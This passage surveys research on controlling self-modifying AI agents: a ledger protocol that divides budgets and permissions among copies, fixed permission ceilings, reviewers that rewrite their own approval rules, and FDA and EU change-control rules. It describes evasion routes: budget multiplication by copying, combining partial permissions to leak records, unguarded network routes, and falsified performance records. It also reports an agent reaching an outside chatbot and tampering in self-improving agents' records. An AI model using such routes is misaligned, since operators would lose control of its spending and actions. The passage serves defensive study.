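To show the danger of copying, Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend up to 100 units and run in one place at a time. It produces two copies, each with a harmless change and each within the original's limits. But if each copy inherits those limits in full, the pair can spend 200 units and run in two places. If every copy kept splitting in two, ten rounds in all would produce 1,024 agents with a combined budget of 102,400 units.

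The protocol prevents this by dividing the budget instead of copying it. At all times,

units already spent + unspent budgets of all active versions ≤ original grant

Suppose the original agent has spent 25 of its 100 units when it splits. The ledger retires it and divides the remaining 75 between the copies, perhaps 45 and 30. If the first copy later splits too, its successors share at most 45. The original and all its successors together can never spend more than 100 units.

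Permissions are harder to divide than money. One version might keep the right to read customers' private records while another keeps the right to send messages outside the company. Together they could leak the records, even though neither could do so alone. The protocol therefore defines a permission as a complete action, including the data involved, its destination and its purpose. A single version must have permission for the whole action, so two versions can't combine partial permissions. The prototype also prevents two active versions from holding the same permission.

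A rollback doesn't restore spent budget. If an agent has used 90 of its 100 units and the operator reinstalls an earlier version, the ledger records that version as a new generation. It needs fresh approval and can spend only the remaining 10 units.

This also partly protects against a restored agent paying the same invoice twice. If the agent repeats its request under the original identifier, the gate returns the old receipt and makes no second payment. But ACRFence found that agents word their commands differently after a restore, and a request with a new identifier would count as a new payment. The budget would then limit the loss but not prevent the second payment.

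The ledger also makes it easier to withdraw permission. If an operator revokes a version, every version descended from it loses its authority at its next action, including any that were offline at the time. The operator can run the same code again only under a new grant from an independent outside authority. Every version must be inactive before that grant takes effect, and a separate ceiling on the whole population still applies.

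### How the protocol performed

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases. For 24 of them, they combined each of six parts of an agent, such as its code or memory rules, with each of four kinds of change: a harmless rewrite, a reduction in permissions, an attempt to gain permissions and an attempt to weaken the controls. The other eight were two legitimate replacements and six attacks, such as splitting a budget or reusing an old approval after a rollback. The prototype was supposed to allow 14 cases and refuse 18.

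The researchers ran every case twice, once through direct commands and once through a message queue, and all 64 decisions were correct. Both routes led to the same ledger, so the matching results mainly show that neither route distorted the requests. A separately written checker gives somewhat stronger evidence. It accepted the records of all 64 runs and rejected all 28 records that the researchers had falsified, even though they had recalculated the hashes to match. The researchers also interrupted a replacement at 16 different points, and the system always recovered with exactly one active version.

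They compared the protocol with simplified versions of four other rules.

| Rule | Correct decisions, out of 32 | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any version while the agent's session is open | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| Reject any version whose code or settings have changed | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate changes |
| Cancel permissions passed on by a revoked agent | 23 | Missed nine violations, including budget splitting and rollback |
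| Check each new version separately against a fixed ceiling | 29 | Missed copying between siblings and two attacks that used inherited permissions |
| Full protocol | 32 | None |

The comparison favours the protocol because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the simplified alternatives. The fixed ceiling's score of 29 also depends on how many cases involved copies or descendants. A fixed ceiling might provide most of the benefit if an operator's agent runs as a single version and never splits, but an operator who keeps several versions running needs the full protocol, because a fixed ceiling would let them multiply the budget.

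The researchers also connected the prototype to two existing self-modifying systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they used its own editing tool to change its code and restarted the modified agent. The gate accepted the new version and refused the old one. But the researchers wrote the edit themselves and did not run the system's improvement loop, so the protocol hasn't yet been tested on an agent that chooses its own changes over many rounds.

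### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol's limits hold if ten assumptions are true. The most demanding assumption is that every outside action passes through the gate. An agent with a saved password for a payment service, or an unguarded network connection, could spend money without the ledger recording it, and the ledger's totals would still add up. If a company's systems have 20 routes to the outside and the company has an independent 1% chance of overlooking each one, the chance of at least one unguarded route is about 18%. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 had found a gap of this kind.

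The gate must also describe each action correctly. Software can check a payment's amount and recipient, but the effect of an email depends on what it says. A gate that registers only "one message sent" would miss customers' records in the text. Dividing permissions among copies therefore works only as well as the gate can identify where a message's contents came from.

The design also assumes that nobody can forge or rewrite the records and that the ledger lists every version's parent. The prototype, which doesn't verify callers or signatures, only partly tests these assumptions. Attestation could show outsiders that the gate is running the approved code, but not that every action goes through the gate.

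Even if all ten assumptions hold, the proofs don't cover an agent's judgement. An agent can still spend its entire budget on foolish payments it has permission to make.

The operator can also replace the gate if someone finds a flaw in its cryptography, whereas nobody can replace Tornado Cash's immutable contracts. But anyone who can rewrite the gate can remove every limit it enforces, so changes to the gate need stricter approval than changes to the agent.

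### Freedom earned under a ceiling

Operators often want to give an agent more freedom once it has proved reliable. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that this is safe only if no amount of good performance can raise the upper limit. In their model, a user sets a ceiling when first granting permission, and from then on

active permissions = proposed permissions that are also within the ceiling

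An outside monitor can reduce the agent's permissions at any time, but can increase them only if the agent meets conditions set in advance. Raising the upper limit on those permissions requires a new grant from the user.

For example, a purchasing agent might start with a limit of $50 a month under a ceiling of $500, and move up to $200 after 100 correct orders. If the agent can falsify its record of orders, it can earn increases it doesn't deserve, but it can never spend more than $500 a month. Wang, Zhang and Shao reported tampering in self-improving agents' records, so this concern is realistic. The user should therefore choose a ceiling they could accept as the limit from the first day. A lower limit protects against a dishonest agent only if raising it requires something the agent can't produce itself, such as the result of an independent test.

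Choosing the ceiling is still difficult. A high one gives little protection, while a low one keeps interrupting useful work.

The model's second check is a list of the kinds of change the permission can survive. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent asks for nothing new. Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change, which can overlap.

| What changes | Example | Usual response |
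|---|---|---|
| The agent's control | A new model, instruction or lasting memory | Re-examine the agent |
| Its capabilities | A new tool or password | Recalculate its permissions |
| Delegation | It hands part of the task to another agent | Give the second agent less authority |
| The stage of the task | It moves from testing code to releasing it | Require a separate permission for each stage |
| What it trusts | Text from a web page becomes a lasting rule | Track the source, and review before major actions |
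| Enforcement | Someone changes the sandbox or the logging | Stop, and require approval from outside |

Code hashes can't detect when an agent moves to a new stage of a task. A coding agent that finishes testing and starts releasing software to customers may not have changed at all, but its mistakes now have much more serious consequences.

Zhang and Zhang offer proofs but no measurements, so nobody knows how often their second check would interrupt an agent needlessly. Their proofs also require every outside action to pass through a gate. They leave open how several versions should share one permission, the problem Zhu and Wang's ledger addresses.

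*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also applies a fixed ceiling, in this case to agents that trade financial assets. An agent's authority can grow, shrink and recover as the evidence about it changes, but it can't exceed the limit that the person or organisation it trades for has declared, and better evidence alone never raises that limit.

### Reviewers that rewrite their own rules

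A fixed limit matters even more when agents can change the approval rules. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a small trial of this at the bank Grupo Santander. Six AI reviewers, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six designs for a system in which computers must agree even if some are faulty. All six designs had already met fixed technical requirements.

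| Rule for accepting a design | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Every reviewer must agree | 0 |
| A rule that the reviewers designed together | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |
| The average score must be at least 0.6 | 6 |

The reviewers' own rule let a reviewer block a design by raising a specific technical objection, but not by expressing general dislike. The reviewers then proposed new settings for this rule. A revision needed the support of four reviewers and got five. It also had to meet conditions that the reviewers couldn't change by vote: designs had to meet the technical requirements to pass, every decision had to be recorded and made within a time limit, and the old rule had to remain available. The rule also couldn't become a simple average, because high scores from some reviewers could then cancel out another's objection.

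The experiment had only one run and one revision, so it shows that such a process can work once, but not what would happen by the tenth revision. The researchers checked the fixed conditions by examining records, but did not prove that they would always hold. They also measured success by the number of designs accepted, which is a risky target. If reviewers kept revising their rule to accept more designs, the rule could end up accepting every design that met the technical requirements, as the simple average did, leaving only the fixed conditions to keep out a bad design.

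### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators also allow change within fixed bounds. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that is regularly retrained, this could mean a new application for each major update. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

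Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how updates reach users.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The company's change control plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated software still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Retraining the software to find tumours would be outside the plan. Lowering the 95% requirement would be too, because a change to the plan itself generally needs a new FDA review.

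The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems. After a "substantial modification", Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

These plans depend on the company to follow them, since no gate stops an update that breaks the plan. The regulator may learn of such an update only through an inspection or after something has gone wrong. Zhu and Wang's evidence rules suggest a stricter approach, in which new software could not run until an independent tester had confirmed the result for that exact version.

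A plan can also allow too much change in small steps. If each update may lower the stroke software's detection rate by one percentage point, ten permitted updates could lower it from 95% to 85%. A fixed minimum prevents this, as does comparing every update with the version that the regulator originally reviewed.

This approach suits self-modifying agents less well than medical software. The maker of the stroke software knows roughly what it will want to change next year, but a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its changes as it runs. Its operator could write a plan that specifies what every version may do and which tests it must pass, but leaves the edits open. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe specific changes that the maker can test, so this one would probably not qualify.
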